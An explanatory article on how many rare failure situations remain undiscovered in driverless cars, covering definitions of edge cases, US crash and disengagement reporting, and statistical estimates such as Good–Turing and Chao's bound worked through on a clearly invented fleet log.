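# How many rare driving failures remain undiscovered in a self-driving car, and whether the number can be known

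## What is an edge case, and when has one been found?

In a self-driving car, software does all the steering, braking and accelerating, with no human driver ready to take over. Robotaxis from companies such as Waymo and Zoox already carry passengers this way, but only inside an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the developer designed the system. Nearly every mile inside that domain is routine, but occasionally a car meets a situation that nothing in its development prepared it for, and it may do the wrong thing. Engineers call these situations edge cases. In Tech Brew, Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Developers find some edge cases and repair the software. Others remain undiscovered, either because no car has met them yet or because a car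 has and nobody realized it. Whether anyone can estimate how many remain depends on what counts as an edge case and what it takes to find one.

The software contains no list of its own faults because of how engineers make it. Much of it consists of neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers start with recorded examples, such as camera images in which people have outlined the pedestrians, or stretches of road together with the path a competent driver took. They run an example through the network, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and adjust each value slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers on the examples and usually on similar situations.

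Training a neural network produces a file of numbers. Even if the network in effect treats anything yellow as a road sign, no line in the file states that rule, so an inspector cannot find the faults by reading it. In practice, people discover a fault by giving the network an input that triggers it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reports that such systems may react unpredictably to new events and may behave inconsistently when inputs are similar. This inconsistency makes testing harder, because a correct response to one stopped fire engine is only weak evidence that the system will respond correctly to the next.

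The system's architecture also affects how easily an engineer can trace a failure. A traditional design splits driving into perception, prediction and planning, and an engineer can inspect what passes between the parts. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) describes a recent shift among researchers towards end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into driving actions. These systems need less hand-labelling of intermediate steps, but they also have fewer intermediate outputs that an engineer can check to find when, for example, the car failed to register a pedestrian.

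### Rare, extreme, or missing from the data

Researchers do not agree on what an edge case is. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) treats "edge case", "corner case" and "out-of-distribution scenario" as names for much the same thing, with the caveat that rarity is subjective. A survey, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), distinguishes the first two. It defines an edge case as a single parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility, and a corner case as a combination of individually normal conditions, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking.

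Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, instead define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention before the car can handle it reasonably and safely. By their definition, an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian is a corner case, and it is an edge case only if the combination produces some new effect in the system's behaviour. A situation the car can handle without special design work was never an edge case, and an edge case stops being one once engineers have identified it and dealt with it. The set of edge cases therefore shrinks as a developer works, and it differs from one developer to the next.

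All these definitions rely on rarity, which is a problem because many failures happen in ordinary situations. According to Tech Brew, many robotaxi mishaps, including Waymo's difficulties around school buses, do not qualify as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, has since moved away from rarity as the test. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* proposes that edge cases are whatever the training data under-represents or lacks, however common it may be on the street. A high-visibility vest, though an ordinary object, is an edge case for a system whose developer collected data only on routes that avoid construction.

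In another example, Koopman's team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A system like that can treat anything yellow as a road sign. Yet a yellow raincoat is not extreme, or even unusual in a wet city.

The hand-held stop sign is a harder case. A car may see a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The only visible clue may be whether the pole touches the road. Any good training set contains many pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but lacks this combination. A student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on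 it is another version of the problem.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give the data-based view a formal shape. Write $D_O$ for the labelled examples that the system saw in training and $P_{D_O}$ for their distribution. A new observation $x$ with correct label $y$ is a corner case exactly when

$$P_{D_O}(x, y) \approx 0.$$

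They separate two ways this happens. Either something unfamiliar, such as an unknown animal, appears in an otherwise ordinary scene, or the whole scene changes while its contents stay familiar, as in fog. The definition removes some oddities of the older example-based lists, one of which classes a traffic jam as an anomaly even though BMW and Daimler sell systems that operate only in traffic jams. Under this definition, a situation also stops being a corner case when engineers add it to the training data.

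No camera image repeats exactly, so "close to zero" in the formula means little until someone chooses a measure of similarity between images and a threshold. Schmidt and colleagues try several measures, including the distance to the nearest training examples. The choice of data set matters just as much. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night driving among its unusual scenarios because 88% of its recordings come from daytime, but night driving is routine for a robotaxi service that runs all night.

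An edge case is a driving situation so rare in the training data, or so absent from it, that the system may handle it wrongly. Koopman's emphasis on training data is right for counting edge cases, but he goes further and holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car shows that it has met one. That seems too strong. If networks can behave inconsistently on similar inputs, some mistakes will happen in situations that the training data covers well, and a definition that includes every mistake cannot help anyone predict one. A kind is a class of edge cases that people treat as one failure, for example "passes a stopped school bus". An encounter is one occasion on which a car meets an edge case, whether or not anyone notices.

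### Encountered, noticed, recorded, repaired

Suppose a robotaxi's software mistakes a child in a yellow raincoat, standing at the kerb on a wet evening, for a road sign. This is an encounter. If the child steps out and the car brakes late, somebody may notice, such as a passenger who complains or an engineer who looks at the recording. The developer has found this kind of failure only when it records the event as an example of that kind. Repair comes later, when engineers gather examples of people in yellow, retrain the network, test it and send new software to the fleet.

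If the child stays on the kerb, the software makes the same error, but the car drives past normally and the log shows an uneventful trip past a sign. If, hypothetically, a child steps out on one pass in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that 500 encounters will go by without a visible incident ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). A developer could therefore meet this kind of case 500 times without finding it. Koopman says of such harmless outcomes that "Getting lucky doesn't scale". With ten times as many cars on the same streets, the first visible incident would come, on average, in a tenth of the time.

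The tools that sort driving recordings can make this loss systematic. *nuReasoning* (2026), a data set of unusual driving, used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to score clips under a written rule. A clip counts as valuable only if the unusual element clearly changed the car's behaviour, for instance by making it brake, swerve, wait or reroute. The rule makes sense for collecting instructive examples of driving, but it leaves out clips in which the car should have braked and did not. A developer's own filters may well be better, but any filter that looks for a reaction will miss such cases. Requests for remote human assistance have a similar limitation, since they depend on the software detecting that something is wrong.

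Under the definition that Schmidt and colleagues use, a corner case stops being one as soon as new training examples of it are added. But Koopman warns that retraining may not change what the car does, and cites the school buses as an example. A developer can therefore find and list a kind of failure without making it any less dangerous.

### Where the records are

In the United States, the main public record is the set of crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA called these crashes a primary source of information on potential defects in automated driving. NHTSA's current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), define a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or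 death. A company must report a crash if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, hospital treatment, an air-bag deployment, a tow-away or any strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or even if the damage is less when the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself.

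A car that drives past a child it never detected does not appear in these reports, and neither does one that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone. An ambulance can also lose minutes behind a stationary robotaxi without any impact for the company to report. In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, including cars that blocked ambulances or drove into active emergency scenes. NHTSA can and does look at such incidents, but it has to learn of them in some other way.

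Many of the crash reports also reveal no edge case, such as those in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind. The reports are hard to sort by type of failure, too. On its page about the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA explains that companies must file before they have verified the facts, that several reports may describe one crash, and that companies need not disclose fleet size or miles driven. So nobody can work out a crash rate from these reports alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, and an outsider would need that field most to classify a crash.

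Recall filings come closer than crash reports to a list of kinds of failure, because each recall concerns a defect rather than a single event. American law requires a manufacturer to recall equipment once someone has identified a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that NHTSA had used its crash data to encourage several voluntary recalls of driving systems. It also described a continuing dispute over whether the recall rules apply to prototypes that a manufacturer operates itself during testing. Because a recall requires someone to notice the problem and judge it serious, the filings omit faults that look minor or have so far caused no harm.

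For years, California kept a third record, of disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" when the technology detects a failure or when safe operation requires it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the totals annually. California DMV (2026) reported that cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the twelve months to the end of November 2025. Disengagement reports are attractive here because they could capture trouble that never became a crash. But a cautious test driver takes over early and often, and after a takeover nobody knows what the car would have done.

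The DMV has since dropped the requirement, in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. During testing, manufacturers must now report cases where a test driver steps in after a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The new figures will contain less noise but may reveal fewer edge cases, since a network that mistakes a raincoat for a sign is working as its developer built it. The rules make up some of the loss by also requiring reports of vehicle immobilizations and hard-braking events, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, though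 both again require the car to have reacted.

The fullest records are the companies' own logs, which outsiders rarely see. Their size makes them hard to use. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Xu and colleagues report a more exact figure from Waymo. They applied automatic criteria for unusual situations to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs and picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept roughly 30% of those miles, or about 0.03% of the total. This figure measures how uncommon difficult situations are rather than how often the car failed, since it may have handled many of them perfectly well.

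Waymo's criteria also depend on labels that software adds to the recordings automatically. These labels describe which objects were present, how they moved, and where they were likely to go next. If the labelling software, like the car, fails to recognise the child in the raincoat, a search for pedestrians will not return that encounter. The camera images are in the recording, but the encounter stays unnoticed until a person happens to watch it.

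### One raincoat or many

Even with a perfect log, the number of kinds of edge case a developer has found depends on which encounters someone decides to group together. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes each stretch of driving by yes-or-no features. If the features are independent, $n$ of them yield $2^n$ classes, so each added feature doubles the number. The paper's example is a car at a T-junction that turns left or goes straight on, with or without oncoming traffic, and with or without a pedestrian crossing. These three features yield $2^3 = 8$ classes. A single recording of a left turn with an oncoming car and a pedestrian crossing covers one of the eight, or 12.5%.

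If a fourth feature is added, rain or no rain, the same recording covers only 6.25% of the classes, even though the driving has not changed. With twenty yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 classes. Some combinations cannot occur (a car cannot overtake where there is only one lane), and Schallau and colleagues use trees of features to remove them, but the number of classes still grows steeply as features are added.

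Published lists of unusual situations differ accordingly. Waymo sorted its logs into 11 categories, one of them "Others". The scoring rule for nuReasoning has 14 labels, including normal driving. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types from their own driving experience, then discarded those that their simulator could not easily show, such as potholes and snow-covered roads, which left more than 50. These numbers reflect what each team wanted the list for, so they don't measure how many kinds exist.

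The number of kinds of failure in the raincoat example depends on how an engineer groups them. An engineer who groups by cause would count one kind, in which the system misses people in bright yellow. An engineer who groups by situation would count at least two, pedestrians in raincoats and construction workers in vests. A third might also separate adults from children, day from night and wet roads from dry ones, which gives eight kinds for the raincoat alone. If the fleet has encountered only adults in raincoats, by day, on wet roads, the first engineer would say that the developer has found the kind, while the third would say that it has found one of eight.

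A workable approach is to group failures into kinds before counting, keep the same grouping throughout the count, and treat every result as relative to that grouping. Counting all the failures that a single repair fixes as one kind would mean the most for safety, but an engineer learns what a repair fixes only after making it. A retrained network may improve on vests but not on raincoats, for example.

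### Known and unknown scenarios

Safety engineers have a standard for failures of this sort. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although no part has broken, because the specification or the performance of the system falls short. (Electrical and electronic malfunctions come under a separate standard, ISO 26262.) As Patel and colleagues summarise it, the standard sorts the scenarios within an operational design domain into four areas:

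| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to evaluate and reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The table separates danger from familiarity, which people often confuse when they talk about edge cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) likewise states that a typical scenario can be critical for safety and that an edge case may or may not be. Area 3 includes kinds of scenario that the fleet has encountered without anyone noticing, as well as kinds that no car has met.

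Engineers have something definite to work on in Area 2. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list its contents. The standard uses the term "triggering conditions" for circumstances that cause a system working as built to react hazardously, and it lists factors to start from when looking for them. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard gives no concrete method for finding new conditions.

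The researchers tried one method on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Experts listed what they thought made it miss vehicles, such as one object hiding another. The researchers fitted a probability model to those guesses and searched for scenes in which the misses were improbable under the model. The experts then examined each scene and either named a new triggering condition or attributed the result to chance. Each newly named condition moves from Area 3 to Area 2. But the method depends on separate ground-truth labels that show which vehicles were really there, and a robotaxi in ordinary service has no such labels. Area 3 also keeps changing because new things keep appearing on the road.

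Four quantities describe where a developer stands at a given moment. Fix a grouping with $K$ kinds, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the next encounter is of kind $i$. The number of kinds found is the length of the developer's list; call that list $F$. The number of kinds unseen is $K - |F|$, which includes those that cars have met and nobody recorded. The unseen share is the probability that the next encounter is of a kind not on the list:

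$$U = \sum_{i \notin F} p_i.$$

Many rare unseen kinds can make up a smaller share of encounters than a few common ones. Nine hundred unseen kinds that each account for one encounter in 100,000 give an unseen share of 0.9%, whereas five at 2% each give 10%. Both the number of unseen kinds and their share also depend on how encounters are grouped. If every difference between two encounters makes a new kind, nearly every encounter is new and $U$ is close to 1. If "the car makes a mistake" is the only kind, $U$ falls to zero after the first recorded mistake.

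The fourth quantity is the rate of fatal failure. If encounters occur $r$ times per mile and an encounter of kind $i$ kills someone with probability $q_i$, the rate per mile is

$$\lambda = r \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i q_i.$$

Splitting or merging kinds of failure doesn't change $\lambda$, because the same deaths occur on the same roads however they are grouped. The sum includes both found and unseen kinds, since a failure on the developer's list keeps causing deaths at the same rate until a repair works.

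## How likely is the next edge case to be of a new kind?

Nobody can compute the unseen share $U$ directly, because the kinds it covers are missing from the developer's list. A developer can still estimate it by counting the kinds that have turned up exactly once, which statisticians call singletons. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is

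$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of singletons and $n$ is the number of encounters in the log.

Kinds already on the list carry information about kinds that nobody has found. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the link by removing each encounter from the log in turn, treating it as the next one the fleet will meet, and then putting it back. The developer would have recognised the removed encounter if another of the same kind remained in the log. It therefore counts as new exactly when it is the only one of its kind, so $f_1$ of the $n$ trials produce a new kind.

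Each trial uses a list built from $n-1$ encounters, so the estimate is exactly right on average for a log of that length. On average, it is slightly too high for the full log, because an extra encounter can only shrink the unseen share.

### A worked example

The following log is invented. A fleet has driven 10 million miles and recorded 1,000 encounters, which its engineers have sorted into 400 kinds.

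| Times recorded | Kinds | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 250 | 250 |
| Twice | 70 | 140 |
| Three times | 30 | 90 |
| Four times | 16 | 64 |
| More often | 34 | 456 |
| **Total** | **400** | **1,000** |

The unseen share is about 250/1,000, or 25%. After 10 million miles, with 400 kinds on the list, about one in four of the next encounters would still be of a kind not on it.

Good's method also covers kinds that the developer has found but rarely recorded. The probability that the next encounter is of a kind recorded exactly $k$ times is about $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$. Kinds recorded once make up 25% of the log, but the probability that the next encounter is of such a kind is only $2 \times 70/1{,}000$, or 14%. For kinds recorded twice it is 9%. Together with the 25% for unseen kinds, this means that about 48% of coming encounters would be of a kind that the developer has recorded at most twice,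 which leaves very few examples for retraining a network. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops a similar measure for machine-learning systems in general, but uses a minimum number of examples per situation instead of dividing situations into seen and unseen.

For a driverless fleet, a rate per mile is often more useful than a share of encounters. If nearly all miles are routine, every mile can count as a draw, and only some draws are of interest. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of the estimator for that situation, which divides the singletons of interest by all draws. After $T$ miles the fleet should therefore meet new kinds at a rate of about

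$$\frac{f_1}{T}$$

per mile. In the invented log that is 250 per 10 million miles, or one new kind per 40,000 miles. The two forms agree, since the fleet records an encounter every 10,000 miles and a quarter of encounters are of new kinds.

A single mile can contain two different kinds of edge case. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, show that the formula still holds when each unit of sampling may contain several kinds or none. Their derivation leaves out one unit at a time and counts the kinds that appear in no other unit. The only change is that $f_1$ is now the number of kinds recorded in exactly one mile.

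### How far off the estimate can be

A different 10 million miles on the same streets would have produced a different number of singletons. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$. For 1,000 encounters, the square root of that is about 2.5 percentage points, so the invented fleet's unseen share is probably between 20% and 30%. Halving that 2.5-point error would take 4,000 encounters, or 40 million miles of driving for this fleet.

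Ayed and colleagues show that if the fleet meets at most $W$ kinds per mile on average, the mean squared error of the per-mile form is at most about $2W/T$. If $W$ is the log's rate of one encounter per 10,000 miles, the root-mean-square error is at most about 4.5 new kinds per million miles, and the estimate is 25. The true rate could therefore easily be one new kind per 34,000 miles or one per 49,000, rather than the estimated one per 40,000.

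Estimates from small logs are much less reliable. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question fifteen times. The answers fall into six groups, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. The researchers had set the true figure at 21%. The close match is partly luck, since one more singleton would have given 27% and one fewer 13%. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when singletons dominate the sample. Here it gives 20.4%. Overall, the correction did about as well as plain Good–Turing on their simulated data.

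Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out the estimate's remaining bias exactly. Writing $f_k$ for the number of kinds recorded exactly $k$ times, they showed that

$$E[U] = \frac{E[f_1]}{n} - \frac{E[f_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[f_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \dots,$$

up to a last term that shrinks exponentially as the log grows. Good–Turing keeps only the first term. In the invented log the second term is 70/499,500, or 0.014 percentage points, and the third is several hundred times smaller. Bias is therefore a trivial problem here compared with chance.

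Keeping all the terms removes nearly all the bias, but Lee and Böhme found that the resulting estimator varied too much from sample to sample to be practical. They then wrote an algorithm that searches through many equivalent forms of the sum for the one with the smallest expected squared error. When there were at least as many samples as kinds, this method beat Good–Turing in more than 96% of runs and had about 80% of its squared error. That modest improvement would cut an error of 2.5 points to about 2.2. The developer cannot tell whether it has enough samples to meet this condition, because it does not know how many kinds there are in total.

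If the log contains no singletons, the formula gives zero, though the true unseen share may be higher. If encounters arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a log without singletons is at most $e^{-E[f_1]}$, where $E[f_1]$ is about $n$ times the average unseen share for logs of that size. If that average were above $3/n$, a log would therefore have no singletons less than 5% of the time, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. For 1,000 encounters, $3/n$ is 0.3%.

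The unseen share can be larger for a particular log than for the average one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) collects bounds from earlier work, which show that the chance of the unseen share exceeding its average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ encounters, the chance of exceeding it by 5.5 percentage points or more is at most about 5%. A developer with no singletons in 1,000 encounters could safely claim an unseen share below about 6%, although the true value is probably far lower.

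All these error figures assume that the developer calculates the estimate only once. A developer that recalculates it every week, and launches as soon as it falls below a target, will tend to launch after a week when few new failures happened to appear. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper bound on the unseen share that stays valid however often the developer recalculates it. For each candidate value $u$ of that share, they imagine a gambler who bets that new failures turn up less often than $u$. The gambler gains a little whenever a test shows nothing new and loses when a new failure appears. If the true share is at least $u$, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence that the share has fallen below $u$. The method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing estimate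 corrected for repeated looks on records of AI agents that write software, but Li and colleagues did not test it on cars.

### Software testing as the discovery of species

Software engineers had already met this problem when testing programs with fuzzers, tools that feed a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for security flaws. A week without finding a flaw does not prove that the program has none. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared the fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest. Each input is an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. Good–Turing then estimates the probability that the next input will take a path that no earlier input has taken.

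This gives the tester an estimate even when no failures have been observed. If the classification separates harmful from harmless behaviour, an undiscovered flaw would appear as a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one cannot exceed the chance that it reveals any new species. Böhme imagines a client who requires that chance to be below $10^{-8}$, and shows how a tester could estimate the extra testing needed to reach that level. A robotaxi developer could likewise sort all driving situations, including harmless ones, into categories and estimate how often a new category appears. But the bound would fail if the categories were too coarse. For example, if "stopped school bus" were already a category, a car illegally passing one would not count as new.

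To test the framework, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on six security-critical open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and both improved with more inputs. An estimate from one run was also fairly representative of other runs of the same length. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that proved interesting, rather than sampling at random, so these results suggest that the method can still work when its assumptions don't fully hold.

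Driving is a harder case than fuzzing. A fuzzer produces inputs with almost no effort. Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion a day, whereas the invented fleet drove 10 million miles for 1,000 encounters. A computer can also assign each input to a path automatically, while engineers have to decide whether two odd situations on the road are the same kind. Finally, Li and colleagues point out that software testers usually want uniform coverage of what a program can do, but the developer of an AI system needs to cover the mix of situations it will meet in use.

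### What driving does to the assumptions

Leaving out one encounter at a time makes sense only if the next encounter comes from the same source as those in the log. The fleet has to sample encounters at random, conditions have to stay stable, and the engineers have to group encounters correctly.

Robotaxi encounters are not independent, because many of the cars drive the same streets on the same day. Suppose a street festival closes a road for a weekend and 200 cars mishandle the diversion. The log grows from 1,000 to 1,200 encounters, and the estimated unseen share drops from 25% to 20.8%, although the developer has learned almost nothing about the rest of the city. The per-mile figure stays at about one new kind per 40,000 miles, so it is safer to quote. Another solution is to count the whole festival as one encounter.

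Neither $f_1$ nor $n$ includes unnoticed encounters, such as the harmless ones with the child in the yellow raincoat, so the 25% is the chance that the next *recorded* encounter will be of a new kind. Better record-keeping may therefore raise the estimate at first, as the developer starts to notice kinds that its cars had already been encountering.

When a car moves to a new city, its old log no longer represents what it will encounter next. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists ordinary differences between places. For example, German drivers must keep to the right-hand lane of a highway when they can, but American drivers need not. Many European city centres separate bicycles from cars, while traffic in India is mostly mixed. Suppose that 30% of encounters in the new city are of kinds that never occur in the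 old one, a share that could not be estimated from the old log. If the rest follow the old pattern, in which 25% of encounters are of kinds not yet in the log, the unseen share on arrival is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.25$, or 47.5%.

The developer can't fully correct for the move. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes comparing the features of the collected scenarios with those of the place where the car will drive, but acknowledges that the true distribution there is unknown. Li and colleagues extend their bound to a changed mix of tasks when the developer knows how the mix has changed. That might work for a service that adds more night driving to a route it already covers, but it can't give a probability for a kind of edge case that never appeared in the old city. The developer would do better to start a new log, though after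 40 encounters in the new city the worst-case error would still be about 12 percentage points.

A change of season causes a similar problem within one city. Popov, in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, treats the probability of a catastrophic failure per mile as typically varying with circumstances. If the invented fleet collected its log between April and October, the 25% applies only to more driving in those months. The first snow could bring a series of new kinds of edge case that could not be predicted from the number of kinds seen once in summer.

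The developer can at least check this estimate against later encounters. It implies about 24 new kinds in the next 100, give or take about five. If 45 turn up, conditions have changed and the old log is a poor basis for predicting new kinds. A software update can change conditions in this way, as can a change in the weather.

Regrouping the same encounters changes the estimate. Suppose an engineer reviews the invented log and decides that 100 of the singletons are variants of common kinds. The number of singletons falls to 150, the unseen share to 15%, and the rate to one new kind per 67,000 miles. Suppose a stricter colleague instead keeps the original singletons and splits each of the 70 pairs into two separate kinds. The number of singletons rises to 390, the unseen share to 39%, and the rate to one new kind per 26,000 miles.

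Li and colleagues offer a practical way to group failures: a developer can class a failure as unseen if none of the developer's existing fixes would deal with it. This comes close to counting by repair, though somebody still has to judge whether an existing fix would have worked. Their mathematics also requires that a seen failure never become unseen again, so an update that undid an old repair would break that rule.

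### Attempts on driving data

The closest published work on driving uses a different calculation, the coupon collector's problem, which involves finding how many random draws it takes to collect every type in a set. Hauer and colleagues added one hypothetical undiscovered type of traffic scenario to the known ones, with an assumed probability, and simulated how many samples it would take to see every type at least once. When the new type made up 0.1% of scenarios, about 3,000 samples were enough to see every type with 95% confidence under three of the four distributions of scenario types they tested. The fourth, which included known types as rare as 0.01%, required 46,007. Three of the four distributions were invented, and the other came from an earlier analysis of American driving data and had only six types.

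Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same test to drone footage of real traffic on German highways. They used machine learning to sort 9,841 training samples into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For a new category with a probability of 0.1%, 95% confidence required 3,853 samples with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The recordings are therefore complete by this test with 64 categories, but far from complete with 128 or 253. The required sample counts are approximate because the researchers ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions needed for their formula.

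The jump probably comes from the known categories. The simulation has to draw all of them as well as the new one, and a category with a single recording among 9,841 takes about 29,500 draws to appear with 95% probability. A finer grouping creates more categories that rare.

Another limitation of the coupon collector's test is that it covers only kinds of edge case that are more common than the probability chosen for the hypothetical new one. If 2,500 kinds each had a probability of 0.01%, all would fall below a threshold of 0.1%, yet together they would account for a quarter of encounters. Good–Turing estimates their combined share, so it suits a heavy tail better.

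Both studies sort traffic situations, such as lane changes, rather than failures of a particular car. In *A Validation Methodology for the Minimization of Unknown Unknowns*, Hejase, Barbier and colleagues (2020) deal more directly with dangerous scenarios, but they aim to find and fix them and do not estimate what share remains unseen. They demonstrate a simulator search on one scenario, an intersection with a traffic light ahead of it. *Blind-Spot Mass* notes that researchers have seldom connected the statistics of unseen events with the risk of deploying machine-learning systems.

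No published study appears to apply Good–Turing to the failure log of a driverless fleet. The obstacle is access to the data, not the mathematics. Hauer and colleagues note that companies developing these systems usually have databases of real driving that show how often each scenario occurs by location and driving task. To check a company's per-mile estimate, an outsider would need its mileage, its list of the kinds of failure seen only once, and the rule its engineers use to decide whether two failures are of the same kind.

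## How many kinds of edge case remain unseen?

A developer that knows its unseen share knows how often its cars will meet something new, but not how many kinds remain unseen. In the invented log, kinds that nobody has found account for about 25% of encounters. That could mean 500 kinds at 0.05% each or 25,000 kinds at 0.001% each. Engineers could work through 500 repairs, but they could hardly work through 25,000 when each kind turns up about once in a billion miles.

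*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates two questions that people sometimes confuse, "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?" In software, this is the difference between the number of bugs that exist and the number that will turn up over some period. The second number is easier to estimate because bugs too rare to appear in that period don't affect it, whereas each of them adds as much to the total as any other bug.

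### A minimum from the rarest kinds

In the 1980s the statistician Anne Chao found a way to put a minimum on the number of unseen kinds. Her formula needs only the number of kinds recorded once, $f_1$, and the number recorded twice, $f_2$. For the invented log, it gives

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{250^2}{2 \times 70} \approx 446.$$

With the 400 kinds already on the list, there would be at least 846 in all.

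The Good–Turing estimates give the same figure. Another 1,000 encounters would include about 250 with unseen kinds and about 140 with the 250 kinds recorded once, or 0.56 encounters for each kind recorded once. If each unseen kind were that common, there would have to be 250/0.56, or 446, of them to produce 250 encounters. But kinds the fleet has missed are, on average, rarer than kinds it has met once, so the true number should be higher.

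The proof is short. Let $\lambda_i$ be the average number of times kind $i$ would appear in a log of this length. If encounters arrive independently at a steady rate, kind $i$ is absent with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$, appears once with probability $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$, and appears twice with probability $\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}/2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives

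$$\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}\Big).$$

In expected counts, this is $E[f_1]^2 \le E[f_0] \times 2E[f_2]$, where $f_0$ is the number of unseen kinds. The two sides are equal only when every kind is equally common. With a heavy tail, the true number of unseen kinds can be many times the minimum.

According to *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017), other disciplines rarely used the bound in its first decade. It spread after Robert Colwell and Jonathan Coddington applied it to biodiversity in 1994. Chao and her collaborators have since developed more sophisticated estimators, but she and Colwell consider the earliest and simplest ones the most useful in biology. In *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2014) argue that an accurate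 minimum is more useful in practice than an inaccurate estimate of the total. That seems right for a driverless fleet too, as long as nobody reports the minimum as the total.

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary from one log to the next as random counts usually do, the minimum has a standard error of about 80, so a cautious developer would claim a minimum of only a little over 300 unseen kinds.

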